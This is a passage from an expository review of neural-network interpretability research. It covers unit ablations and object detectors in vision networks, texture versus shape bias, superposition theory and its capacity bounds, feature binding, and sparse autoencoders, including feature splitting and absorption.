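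Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network, also trained on scenes. They measured how well the network could tell one class from all the others, a task where guessing scores 50 percent. For ski resorts, the four most important of the layer's 512 units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered the score from 81.4 to 64.0 percent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5, while accuracy over all classes fell by less than a percentage point. When they removed the 492 units outside the top 20, the score for ski resorts was still 77.7 percent. Removing each class's top 20 units gave an average score of 53.0 percent across all 365 classes.

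Even when the score falls to near 50, the remaining units may still distinguish ski resorts from other places. A network that never answers "ski resort" scores 50, and removing the units that favour that answer could make the network stop giving it. Bau and colleagues did no retraining, so their result is about which units the later layers use. Those layers use a small number of units for each class, and the units that are important to many classes tend to match nameable concepts best, which is some evidence that different computations share the same concept.

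Freiesleben is more sceptical of the evidence. He says that removing units typically lowers performance on a class by about 8 percent, and he expects that removing all 37 airplane units from the network where Bau's team found them would do little harm. The group removals in VGG-16 make this seem less likely, but they don't rule it out, because the 20 units removed for ski resorts detect several different things.

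Networks that generate pictures allow a more direct test, because the effect of a unit is visible in the picture. In a network that generates pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues switched off 20 tree units. More than half of the tree area disappeared, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door units added doors in plausible places, such as where a window had been, but not in the sky. So these units influence whether a door appears, but the rest of the network does too.

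All these experiments start from a trained network, so they can't show whether it needed selective units in the first place. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) therefore penalized class selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that the networks did not need to learn selectivity, and that learning it sometimes made them worse. Selective units may be more useful early in training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing them does more damage during the first passes through the training data than later.

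### How good is a butterfly detector?

A unit can matter to a class without being a reliable detector of it. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, ran 721,536 correctly classified photographs through an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and examined about 5,200 units in its last three hidden layers. A strict grandmother unit would respond more strongly to every picture of its class than to any other picture. They found none. The best was a unit for Monarch butterflies, and only 8 percent of the Monarchs excited it more than every other picture did. (One odd picture can spoil this score, but allowing 5 percent errors gave similar results.)

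Another Monarch unit shows how the pictures from the previous section can mislead. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 are Monarchs, but its activation is exactly zero for 72 of the 1,241 Monarchs in the collection. This fits what Zimmermann and colleagues found: people who have seen a unit's strongest examples can't predict its weaker responses well.

Gale and colleagues also looked for each unit's best threshold, the one that maximises

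(share of the class above it) + (share of all other pictures below it) − 1.

For every unit, at least 96 percent of the pictures above this threshold showed something other than the unit's class. Even a fairly selective unit can have an error rate this high when its class is rare. Only about one picture in 580 is a Monarch, so if a unit responded to all the Monarchs and to just 10 percent of the other pictures, 98 percent of the pictures it responded to would still show something else.

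They suggest that such units respond to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than elsewhere. A unit that detects Monarchs poorly could still be good at detecting, say, orange patches with black borders. The results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that each object has its own neuron, but much weaker evidence against the idea that each feature does.

Strict grandmother units do exist in some artificial networks. Bowers, one of Gale's co-authors, had found units that responded only to a single letter or word in small networks trained to remember several words at once. These units did not appear when the words came one at a time. Bowers attributes this to a problem that Hinton and colleagues had described for several dots on a plane, where overlapping patterns merge if they are active together. AlexNet only has to name one object per picture, so it has less need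 to keep its patterns separate. However, the memory networks were also far smaller, and Gale and colleagues accept that size may explain the difference.

### Wheels below, windows above

If no single unit reliably detects a whole object, the network has to combine partial evidence. It could check whether the object's parts are in the right arrangement, or it could add up local clues wherever they occur. Only the second method would classify a car with its wheels on the roof as a car.

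The car neuron that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1 is the best-known example of assembly. It takes input from earlier neurons that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Its output at position *p* is

car(*p*) = max(0, *b* + Σₖ Σ_d *W*ₖ(*d*) · *h*ₖ(*p* + *d*)),

where *h*ₖ(*p* + *d*) is the output of detector *k* at a distance and direction *d* from *p*, *W*ₖ(*d*) is the weight for that offset, and *b* is a constant. If the neuron looks at a 5-by-5 grid of positions, each detector has 25 weights, and a person can view them as a small map. The map for windows is positive at the top and the map for wheels is positive at the bottom, so the same parts in the wrong places excite the neuron less.

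The circuit for detecting dog heads is longer. Over three layers, one set of neurons responds to heads facing left and a mirrored set responds to heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other. Later neurons respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues were surprised, since the network could have just detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They add that some more direct routes to the later head detectors bypass the two sets.

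These circuits are good evidence that some neurons are sensitive to arrangement. But each neuron still computes a weighted sum with a cut-off, so wheels in the right place might activate the car neuron without any windows. A neuron's weights also don't show how much the classifier's final answer depends on that neuron.

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, mapped such connections across whole networks without reading individual weights. For one class, such as tow trucks, they divided 50 photographs into regions with similar activations, working backwards from the last layer and splitting each region into smaller ones at every earlier layer. Then, separately for each layer, they grouped similar regions from different photographs and treated the centre of each group as a concept. To measure whether an earlier concept feeds a later one, they took a direction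 for the earlier concept and asked whether a small step along it would bring the later layer's activation closer to the later concept's centre. The strength of the connection is

*e* = (examples of the later concept for which the step helps) / (all its examples).

In VGG-16, concepts for wheels and patches of asphalt in layer 8 both contribute to a concept in layer 9 that looks like a wheel on the road. Across three networks, the number of concepts per class peaked at around 20 about a third of the way through the network, then fell to about two at the end, typically the object and its background. Kowal and colleagues also traced a case where ResNet-50 misclassified a tricycle as a rickshaw. The wheel and handlebars matched tricycle concepts, but the folding hood and the background matched rickshaw concepts from the second of the four layers they examined.

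Pushing activations away from one of these concepts lowers accuracy faster than pushing them in a random direction, so the concepts are not arbitrary. However, *e* measures how often a step helps but not by how much, and it doesn't account for where the wheel is relative to the asphalt. The method also finds concepts in each layer separately, so a concept spread across several layers would appear as several strongly connected concepts.

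### Classifying from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that cannot detect features larger than a small patch of the image. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which most of the operations that combined neighbouring positions now process each position separately. Each output of the last convolutional layer therefore depends on a square patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The network scores every patch for all 1,000 classes, then averages each class's scores across the patches. The average does not depend on where the patches were in the image, so a picture of five detached wheels could score higher for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

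The table gives the share of test pictures for which the network's top five guesses included the right class. The last column is for networks trained and tested on stylised pictures, which are explained below.

| Largest patch the network can use | ImageNet | Stylised ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 pixels (BagNet) | 70.0 | 10.0 |
| 17 × 17 pixels (BagNet) | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| 33 × 33 pixels (BagNet) | 86.4 | 48.9 |
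| No such limit (ResNet-50) | 92.9 | 79.0 |

BagNets, which classify an image using only small patches of it, can match AlexNet with patches 17 pixels a side, each about half a percent of the picture. They recognise the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers often pose with their catch.

This accuracy shows that ImageNet photographs contain so many local clues that a network can classify most of them without knowing how the parts fit together. It doesn't show that ResNet-50 ignores the arrangement, because a network could reach the same answers with or without it. If arrangement helps with some of the pictures that BagNets get wrong, training to reduce error would tend to make a network use it if it can.

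Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs in a way that preserved local textures but destroyed the overall shape, and the accuracy of VGG-16, an ordinary network, fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 percent. They also compared VGG-16 with BagNets, which classify an image by adding up evidence from small patches. They covered parts of a picture one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet with small enough patches, the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects. This was nearly true of VGG-16 when the covered parts were more than 30 pixels apart, so it seems to add up local evidence in much the same way. Distant parts of the image interacted more in deeper, more accurate networks.

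### Texture, or shape on a small scale

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images whose shape and texture belonged to different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks classified each image into one of 16 categories. When the answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 95.9 percent of the time for people, 22.1 percent for ResNet-50 and 17.2 percent for VGG-16.

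When shape and texture conflicted, GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, classified images by shape 31.2 percent of the time. Olah and colleagues found the car circuit in this same network design. A network can therefore contain neurons that are sensitive to arrangement and still rely mostly on texture when the two conflict.

The preference for texture comes largely from the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. BagNets did badly on these pictures, as the table shows. A ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape 81 percent of the time.

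In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) think the original test was unfair. The borrowed textures included bits of outline and covered the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape. The researchers instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its accuracy each network kept. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80 percent when they smoothed away fine texture, and 83 percent when they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6-by-6 grid it kept only 28 percent, while people kept 76 percent. The researchers conclude that these networks depend mostly on local shape.

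The comparison with texture is not quite even because, by the paper's own measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture, whereas the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Comparing the two shuffles is more informative. The pieces are about 75 pixels wide in the coarser shuffle and 37 in the finer one, so ResNet-50 seems to rely on the arrangement within a 75-pixel piece but not much beyond it. Some of the loss may come from the extra cuts, which add false edges. With a more modern training recipe, the same design kept 62 percent under the finer shuffle, so this weakness also depends on training.

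### The same pieces in a different order

The cleanest recent test of whether networks use the arrangement of parts is in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). Doshi, Konkle and colleagues used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it recognises both. With nine categories, guessing succeeds about once in 81 tries. BagNets, which classify images from small patches without using their arrangement, did hardly better, so the seams between pieces offer no useful clues.

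Anagram scores among 86 networks ranged from almost zero to nearly human, and networks with similar ImageNet accuracy can score very differently. A vision transformer trained on labelled photographs gets 76.35 percent on ImageNet and 23.61 percent on the anagrams. SigLIP, a vision transformer of the same size trained to match pictures with captions, gets 74.96 percent on ImageNet and 77.78 percent on the anagrams. Training on stylised pictures makes a network prefer shape to texture but hardly improves its anagram score, so preferring shape when the two conflict is evidently different from being able to put a shape together.

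In a vision transformer, patches exchange information only through attention, so Doshi and colleagues could disrupt the assembly by restricting attention. They used DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, whose anagram score is 61.11 percent. In one layer at a time, they let each patch receive information only from patches at most two steps away. The score dropped sharply when they did this in the middle layers. The score changed little when they instead blocked the nearby patches and left the distant ones. The transformer trained on labels was less sensitive to losing information from distant patches.

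The best current vision transformers assemble objects, much of it in their middle layers, while many older classifiers rely on small-scale shape and texture. Keeping several objects apart is still harder than assembling one. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues gave CLIP a picture of a red square and a green circle with the words "a green square". A map of the regions that contributed to the match highlighted both objects, although neither fits the description.

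Long-range exchange also makes it harder to say where a part is represented. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, found that in modern pretrained transformers, the activations for one part of an object carry information about the other parts to a large extent. If a researcher can read a bird's head colour from the patches that cover its wing, that colour is not represented only in the head patches. Classifiers meant to provide part-by-part explanations may therefore be using information from the whole bird.

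A different design can separate an object's parts better. *RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers* (2026) describes a transformer whose patches communicate only through a small set of extra vectors called registers. Without part labels during training, each register comes to cover a region that resembles a part, such as a head or a wing, and registers behave consistently across related categories. Restricting communication this way probably encourages the division, so the result is not evidence that ordinary transformers divide objects the same way.

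## How one layer can hold more concepts than it has neurons

If concepts rarely have neurons of their own, they might still have directions. But a layer of *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, and a language model seems to know more than a few thousand things. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah points out that the company's model Claude knows about small coffee shops in San Francisco and can answer questions about street intersections there. His team had extracted about 13 million candidate features from Claude. These covered some of the city's neighbourhoods but not its coffee shops, so he guessed that the real number was at least a hundred times larger. (This assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature. A model could also describe one by combining features for coffee, a street and so on, which would take far fewer.)

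Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as a way for a layer to hold more features than it has neurons. In superposition, the features' directions overlap slightly, which works as long as few features are present at once.

### Three features in two dimensions

The theory treats a layer's activation as a sum,

*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*w*ₘ,

where *f*ᵢ is the value of feature *i* on the current input and *w*ᵢ is its direction, a vector of length 1. Features that occur together add up, and a stronger feature contributes a longer vector pointing the same way. Olah calls a representation with these two properties linear, and separates this from the claim that every feature has just one dimension.

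Reading along the direction of feature *i* gives

*w*ᵢ·*h* = *f*ᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ *f*ⱼ(*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ).

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles.

In a layer with two neurons, three features can have directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is about −0.5. The next layer takes the dot product of this layer's output with each direction and, like the neurons in InceptionV1, replaces negative results with zero.

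| Feature values | Activation | Readouts | Negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature on, the readout is exact. With two fully on, it shows both at half their true values. If one of the two is much weaker, it doesn't appear in the readout. With all three fully on, the activation is the same as with none on, so no method could tell the two cases apart.

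Sparsity matters because the layer represents an input perfectly when only one of the three features is on. If each feature is on in 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, then 99 percent of the inputs with any feature on have exactly one on. If each feature is on in half of inputs, 57 percent of the inputs with any feature on have two or three on.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same triangle to store amounts of red, green and blue. If no colour contains more than two of the three, each point in the plane corresponds to exactly one colour, so a better readout can recover both amounts exactly. Without that restriction, a dark red has the same activation as a medium salmon. With it, the layer can't represent salmon or white, because they contain all three.

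Overlap can also make a linear probe's results misleading. Shi and colleagues put two features, each either on or off, in a single dimension pointing in opposite directions, so that *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. Taking the positive part of *h* recovers the first feature and taking the positive part of −*h* recovers the second, except when both are on. As the features become rarer, the *R*² of this readout approaches 1, while that of the best linear probe stays at 0.5.

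Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct it. Depending on how rare and important a feature was, it got its own dimension, shared dimensions with other features or was dropped. The features that shared dimensions formed arrangements such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. So ordinary training can produce superposition, at least when the experimenter supplies the features.

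Those features were mostly independent of one another, unlike the words in a text. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) had networks compress lists of words that occur together in internet text. They found that interference between related features can help. For example, if "dog" and "leash" often appear together, giving them similar directions makes each strengthen the readout of the other. So the idea that networks push directions as far apart as possible is incomplete for realistic data.

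### Mixed neurons without overlap

Polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition, as the rotated dog and car from the beginning show. Both neurons respond to both things, but the product of the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so they are still at right angles. A picture with both a dog and a car gives the activation (0, 1.41), and reading along each direction gives 1, so neither concept reduces the other's reading.

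Polysemantic neurons can also appear in layers with at least as many neurons as features. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others in which this happened. The random starting weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for several features, and training that rewarded sparse activity then kept those features on that neuron. Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to the mixed neurons of a real network, so the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars could be due to any of them. Evidence for superposition has to show that features have overlapping directions and that their values can still be recovered. The strongest evidence would be recovering more features than the layer has dimensions.

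### Composition and superposition

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart credited distributed representations with efficiency and generalisation. In a 2023 note, Olah argues that these benefits come from different strategies, which compete for the same space. He borrows an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, in which neurons that are either on or off represent coloured shapes. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes.

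A local code uses 16 neurons, one for each combination of color and shape. It can represent a red circle and a blue square together, and a neuron in the next layer can select any set of combinations, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles. A linear probe would detect "red" in this code, although Olah doesn't think the code has a red feature, only features for red circles, red squares and so on.

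A compositional code uses eight neurons, four for colours and four for shapes, and represents a green square by activating the green neuron and the square neuron. What the next layer has learned about green also applies to green shapes that were not in its training data, and colour and shape are both easy to read out.

A dense code needs only four neurons, because four on-off units have 16 possible patterns, enough to give each combination of colour and shape its own. This is an extreme form of superposition. It can store completely unrelated things, but a linear readout can't pick out most colours or shapes, and learning about one green thing may not transfer to another.

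The number of neurons a layer needs depends on which combinations of features can occur. If *m* features can occur in any combination, telling all 2ᵐ combinations apart takes *m* on-off neurons. If only one feature can occur at a time, *n* neurons can distinguish 2ⁿ of them. Sparse features fall between these two cases. Most combinations of "French", "mentions a dog", "about tax law" and a million others never occur, so the patterns they would have used can represent other features. In Thorpe's mixed code, for example, two neurons together represent green, two others represent square, and each neuron helps represent several colours or several shapes.

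The compositional part matters most for the question of discrete concepts. A researcher can hope to understand a network one feature at a time if it combines features, but not if it represents every situation with an unrelated pattern, because those patterns have no smaller parts to find.

### Which feature belongs to what

The compositional code fails when there are two objects. A red circle with a blue square turns on the same neurons as a blue circle with a red square. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) makes the same point about a duck perched on a capybara. If the activation is only the duck vector plus the capybara vector, it is the same when the capybara is on top.

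One remedy they discuss is to transform a vector according to its role before adding it. The scene becomes *Ax* + *By*, where *x* is the animal on top, *y* is the animal below, and *A* and *B* are fixed matrices. Swapping the animals now changes the sum. But "duck" now has one direction as the upper animal and another as the lower, so someone listing the model's features would count it twice.

Language models seem to do something of this kind. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, replaced models' representations with a formula that multiplies each word's vector by a vector for its role and adds up the products, and the models behaved much as before. By editing the role in a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the researchers could make a model act as if the lawyer were the clever one.

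Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave the model Qwen3-32B descriptions of several characters in a row. While it read about one character, its activations also contained the previous character's trait, along a direction largely unrelated to the one used for the current character's trait. The model used this second copy to answer who came after whom, but not to answer which character was tall, even though a probe could read that answer from the copy. Different computations therefore used different directions for the same trait, which counts against the concept having a single place in the fullest sense.

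How binding works in general is still an open question. Many of the models Bogdan and Lindsey tested could not work out who prepares what from "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could. In *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026), Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues could read who did what to whom from the full residual stream of three models, but hardly at all from the part that is easiest to translate into words.

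### How many features fit

Three directions in two dimensions already overlap considerably, but large layers have far more room. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard result that two random directions in *n* dimensions have at most a 2·exp(−*nμ*²/2) chance of overlapping by more than *μ*. For the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B's residual stream, this guarantees room for about 28,000 directions if no two may overlap by more than 0.1, and more than 10¹⁷ if the limit is 0.2.

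Small overlaps add up, however. With a limit of 0.2, five other active features could together produce interference of 1, as large as the signal itself. What matters is therefore *k*, the number of features that may be active at once. Garg and colleagues require one fixed linear readout per feature to be accurate to within *ε* on every input with at most *k* active features, whose values lie between −1 and 1. To keep the total interference below *ε*, it is enough to keep each overlap below *ε*/*k*, and random directions achieve this with a width proportional to

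*k*² log *m* / *ε*²,

where *m* is the total number of features. They also prove that no arrangement can do much better. For a fixed *ε* and a large enough *m*, the width must be at least proportional to (*k*²/log *k*)·log(*m*/*k*). The number of stored features can thus grow exponentially with the width, but doubling the number that may be active together requires a layer nearly four times as wide.

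Sparse optimisation needs much less width than reading each feature separately. It picks the set of feature values with the smallest total size among those that would produce the observed activation. If the feature directions are suitable, as random ones usually are, this recovers the values exactly at a width proportional to *k* log(*m*/*k*), so doubling *k* only about doubles the width.

A network can't run such a search in one step, since each neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum and applies a simple function to it. Garg and colleagues show that for features that are either on or off, adding a constant to this sum and applying an increasing function doesn't improve the worst case much. If the function's output is always higher when a feature is on, the weighted sum must already have been higher.

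A readout can handle more active features on typical inputs than on the worst ones. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study the readout that sets negative values to zero, and consider only whether it identifies which features are active. For well-spread directions, it works on every input with up to about √*n* active features, which agrees with the quadratic rule. If the active features are chosen at random, it almost always works with up to about *n*/log *m* of them. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, these limits are roughly 60 and 300 active features, ignoring constant factors.

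Garg and colleagues also complicate the idea that a feature has a single direction. Suppose a layer stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.8, 0.6), which overlap heavily. Reading "cat" along (1, −1.33) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". This readout is perfect, but its direction is more than 50 degrees from the one in which the layer stores "cat". With many dimensions, the two directions can be almost at right angles. The direction a probe finds for "cat" may therefore be the wrong one to add when a researcher wants to activate that concept in the model. However, the two directions must nearly coincide if the storage and readout vectors both have lengths close to 1 and the readout error is small.

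### Storing features and computing new ones

A layer that stores "dog" and "asleep" doesn't yet have a feature for "dog and asleep". Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, compare how many neurons are needed to store features and to compute them. When only a few features are on at once, storing *m* on-off features takes a number of neurons proportional to log *m*. Computing *m* chosen combinations of two inputs takes at least about √(*m* log *m*) neurons.

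The reason is that the weights have to specify which pairs to combine. Specifying a list of *m* pairs takes about *m* log *m* bits, while a layer with *n* inputs and *n* outputs has only *n*² weights. With a fixed number of layers and a fixed precision per weight, *n* neurons can therefore compute at most about *n*²/log *n* such features. Adler and Shavit give a construction that comes close to this limit. The limit applies to a design that must be able to compute any list of pairs, depending on its weights, so a network that computes one particular list may need fewer neurons.

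Shi and colleagues describe an efficient way to compute all pairs of inputs at once. Each neuron connects to a random selection of inputs and turns on when at least two of them are on. To check for a sleeping dog, one averages the neurons connected to both "dog" and "asleep". Because even suitable random networks make every pair readable in this way, a successful probe for "dog and asleep" could be picking up a by-product of random weights that the model never uses.

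Whether training finds such solutions is less clear. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over a network with 50 neurons that had to set the negative values of 100 features to zero. The network seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, but a later study found that this advantage came from an unintended mixing of the features in the task. Without the mixing, a network trained on squared error handled half the features and ignored the rest. When the researchers penalised large errors more heavily, the network shared its neurons among features, with five to seven neurons for each feature and ten to twelve features for each neuron.

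### The assumption behind the theory

These results show that a layer can keep many features separate without giving each its own neuron. But they all start from a list of features, which researchers don't have when they study a trained network. Any activation can be written as a sum of vectors, so writing it that way proves very little about the network's features.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) postulate that a true list of features exists and ask what would follow. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most *K* features from the list, that combinations of up to 2*K* directions remain distinguishable, and that the inputs include enough varied examples of every combination of *K* features. Under these assumptions, no other list can describe the activations exactly with fewer features per input, and any shorter list needs at least twice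 as many features for some inputs. Similarly, a language with a word for "sidewalk-tree" but none for "tree" must describe a tree in a field with two concepts instead of one, as a sidewalk-tree without the sidewalk.

Requiring every combination of concepts to appear in the data is a strong condition, because many real concepts are nested. A text about dogs is always about animals, so no input contains "dog" without "animal". Peng and colleagues show that in such cases one can subtract some of the "animal" direction from the "dog" direction and raise the value of "animal" to compensate. This changes neither the activations nor when either feature is on. The data could therefore determine which inputs contain "dog" but leave the direction for "dog" ambiguous.

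If the postulate holds, learned dictionaries of different sizes should share the most common features. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild activations from a few learned directions. About 70 percent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 directions had a match in each of five larger dictionaries. They counted directions up to about 45 degrees apart as matches, and random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost never that close.

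## Whether activations break down into one fixed list of features

If a network has a true list of features, researchers could try to learn it from the network's activations. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which, unlike a probe, doesn't need anyone to name a concept first. It takes a very large number of activations from one layer and learns a dictionary of directions from which it can rebuild each activation. Researchers call each entry in this dictionary a latent, and then work out what it might stand for by looking at the inputs that activate it.

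### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns an activation *h* into a much longer list of numbers, one for each latent:

*zᵢ* = max(0, *eᵢ*·*h* + *bᵢ*),

where *eᵢ* is the direction along which the encoder reads latent *i*, and *bᵢ* is a constant. Most of these numbers should be zero, which makes the list a sparse code. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions *dᵢ* of the active latents:

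*ĥ* = *c* + *z*₁*d*₁ + … + *z*_F *d*_F,

where *F* is the number of latents and *c* is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁‖*d*₁‖ + … + *z*_F‖*d*_F‖).

The first term is the reconstruction error. Without the second term, a dictionary with more latents than dimensions could rebuild every activation perfectly in countless ways, most of them with many latents active. Ideally the second term would count the active latents, but a count changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't reduce it gradually. The second term instead penalizes the total size of the latents, which pushes small values to zero, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The lengths ‖*dᵢ*‖ prevent training from lowering the penalty just by shrinking the latents and lengthening their directions. The penalty also makes the active latents systematically too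 weak, so many newer versions, known as TopK, drop it and keep only the *k* largest latents on each input.

The previous section's readout of three features in two dimensions is a small encoder of this kind. It makes mistakes when several features are on at once, but training averages the error over all inputs, so mistakes on rare combinations can add little to the average.

### The Golden Gate Bridge in Claude

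Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. In each, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token. In a sample of ten million tokens, 2 percent of the latents in the smallest autoencoder and 65 percent of those in the largest were never active.

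One latent in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all the texts that activate it most strongly mention the bridge, and it responds more weakly to some other bridges and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and this latent had the highest average activation each time. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. As with the Halle Berry neuron in CLIP, it's hard to think of a superficial property that all these inputs share.

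When the researchers fixed the latent at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another latent responds to errors in code, such as a misspelled variable name or a division by zero. It responds to them in several programming languages, but not to misspellings in English prose. Raising this latent's value made the model produce an error message for correct code, and setting it far below zero made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault.

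Values this far outside the normal range might have odd effects, but some experiments used ordinary values. In one, the model had to complete "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" with "sad" or "happy". Removing either a latent for wanting to be alone or one for sadness reduced the model's preference for "sad" more than removing any other active latent did.

These latents are generally distinct from individual neurons. In a random sample of latents from the smallest dictionary, 82 percent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Randomly chosen latents were also easier to describe than randomly chosen neurons. So a large language model contains directions that respond to one nameable thing and affect its behaviour in the expected way. It is harder to establish whether the dictionary is the network's own list of features, because a latent could have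 these properties even if another dictionary divided the same activations differently.

### Larger dictionaries divide things differently

Of the three dictionaries trained on Claude's activations, the smallest has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven more specific ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. The specific latents in larger dictionaries often seem to replace the general one. Splitting would not be a problem for the idea of one fixed list if larger dictionaries kept the general latent and added the specific ones, as one might expect if the network had features for both.

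Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a dictionary could be the one correct list of features. Such a list would have to be unique, complete and made of parts that don't divide further. They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They then added latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Latents that pointed more than about 45 degrees away from every latent in the smaller dictionary usually reduced its reconstruction error, because they captured something it had missed. Latents with a closer match usually increased the error, because the dictionary then represented the same thing twice.

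"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether latents divide further by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first one's latents. The second autoencoder broke a latent for Einstein into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. These parts resembled latents from smaller sparse autoencoders.

The sparsity penalty can produce such combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes along six directions at right angles. A dictionary with one latent for each direction uses two of them for a blue square, each with a value of 1, so the penalty is 2*λ*. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each coloured shape, uses only one. That latent's direction is the sum of "blue" and "square", scaled to length 1, and its value is √2, so the penalty is about 1.41*λ*. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation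 perfectly, so the lower penalty makes training favour the nine combinations over the six features that the network uses, given enough latents.

The Einstein result shows that making a dictionary larger doesn't reliably bring it closer to indivisible parts. It doesn't quite show that the network lacks an Einstein feature. Prieto and colleagues found that networks tend to give similar directions to words that occur together, so an Einstein feature might point partly towards "scientist" and would then divide in much the same way.

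### A latent for S that misses "short"

Concepts that contain other concepts cause a problem that is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied dictionaries that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemma 2 2B. One latent seems to mean "starts with S" and is active on most words that do. But it is inactive on "short", even though the model can name the word's first letter.

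A separate latent for "short" represented the first letter in place of the main S latent. Its direction mostly represents the word itself, but it has a small component along the S direction, about a fifth as large as the main S latent's. Because it is also about five times as active, it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Removing it affected the model's naming of the letter far more than removing any other latent, but had little effect when the researchers first subtracted the S component from its direction.

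Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and it reduces the penalty by the same amount as in the blue square example. Let *s* and *t* be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short". Other S words have the activation *s*, and "short" has *s* + *t*. If the encoder computes the S latent by taking the dot product with *s* − *t*, the result is 1 for other S words and 0 for "short". A second latent with the direction (*s* + *t*)/√2 can then reconstruct "short" by itself. The reconstruction is still exact, and the penalty on "short" falls from 2*λ* to 1.41*λ*.

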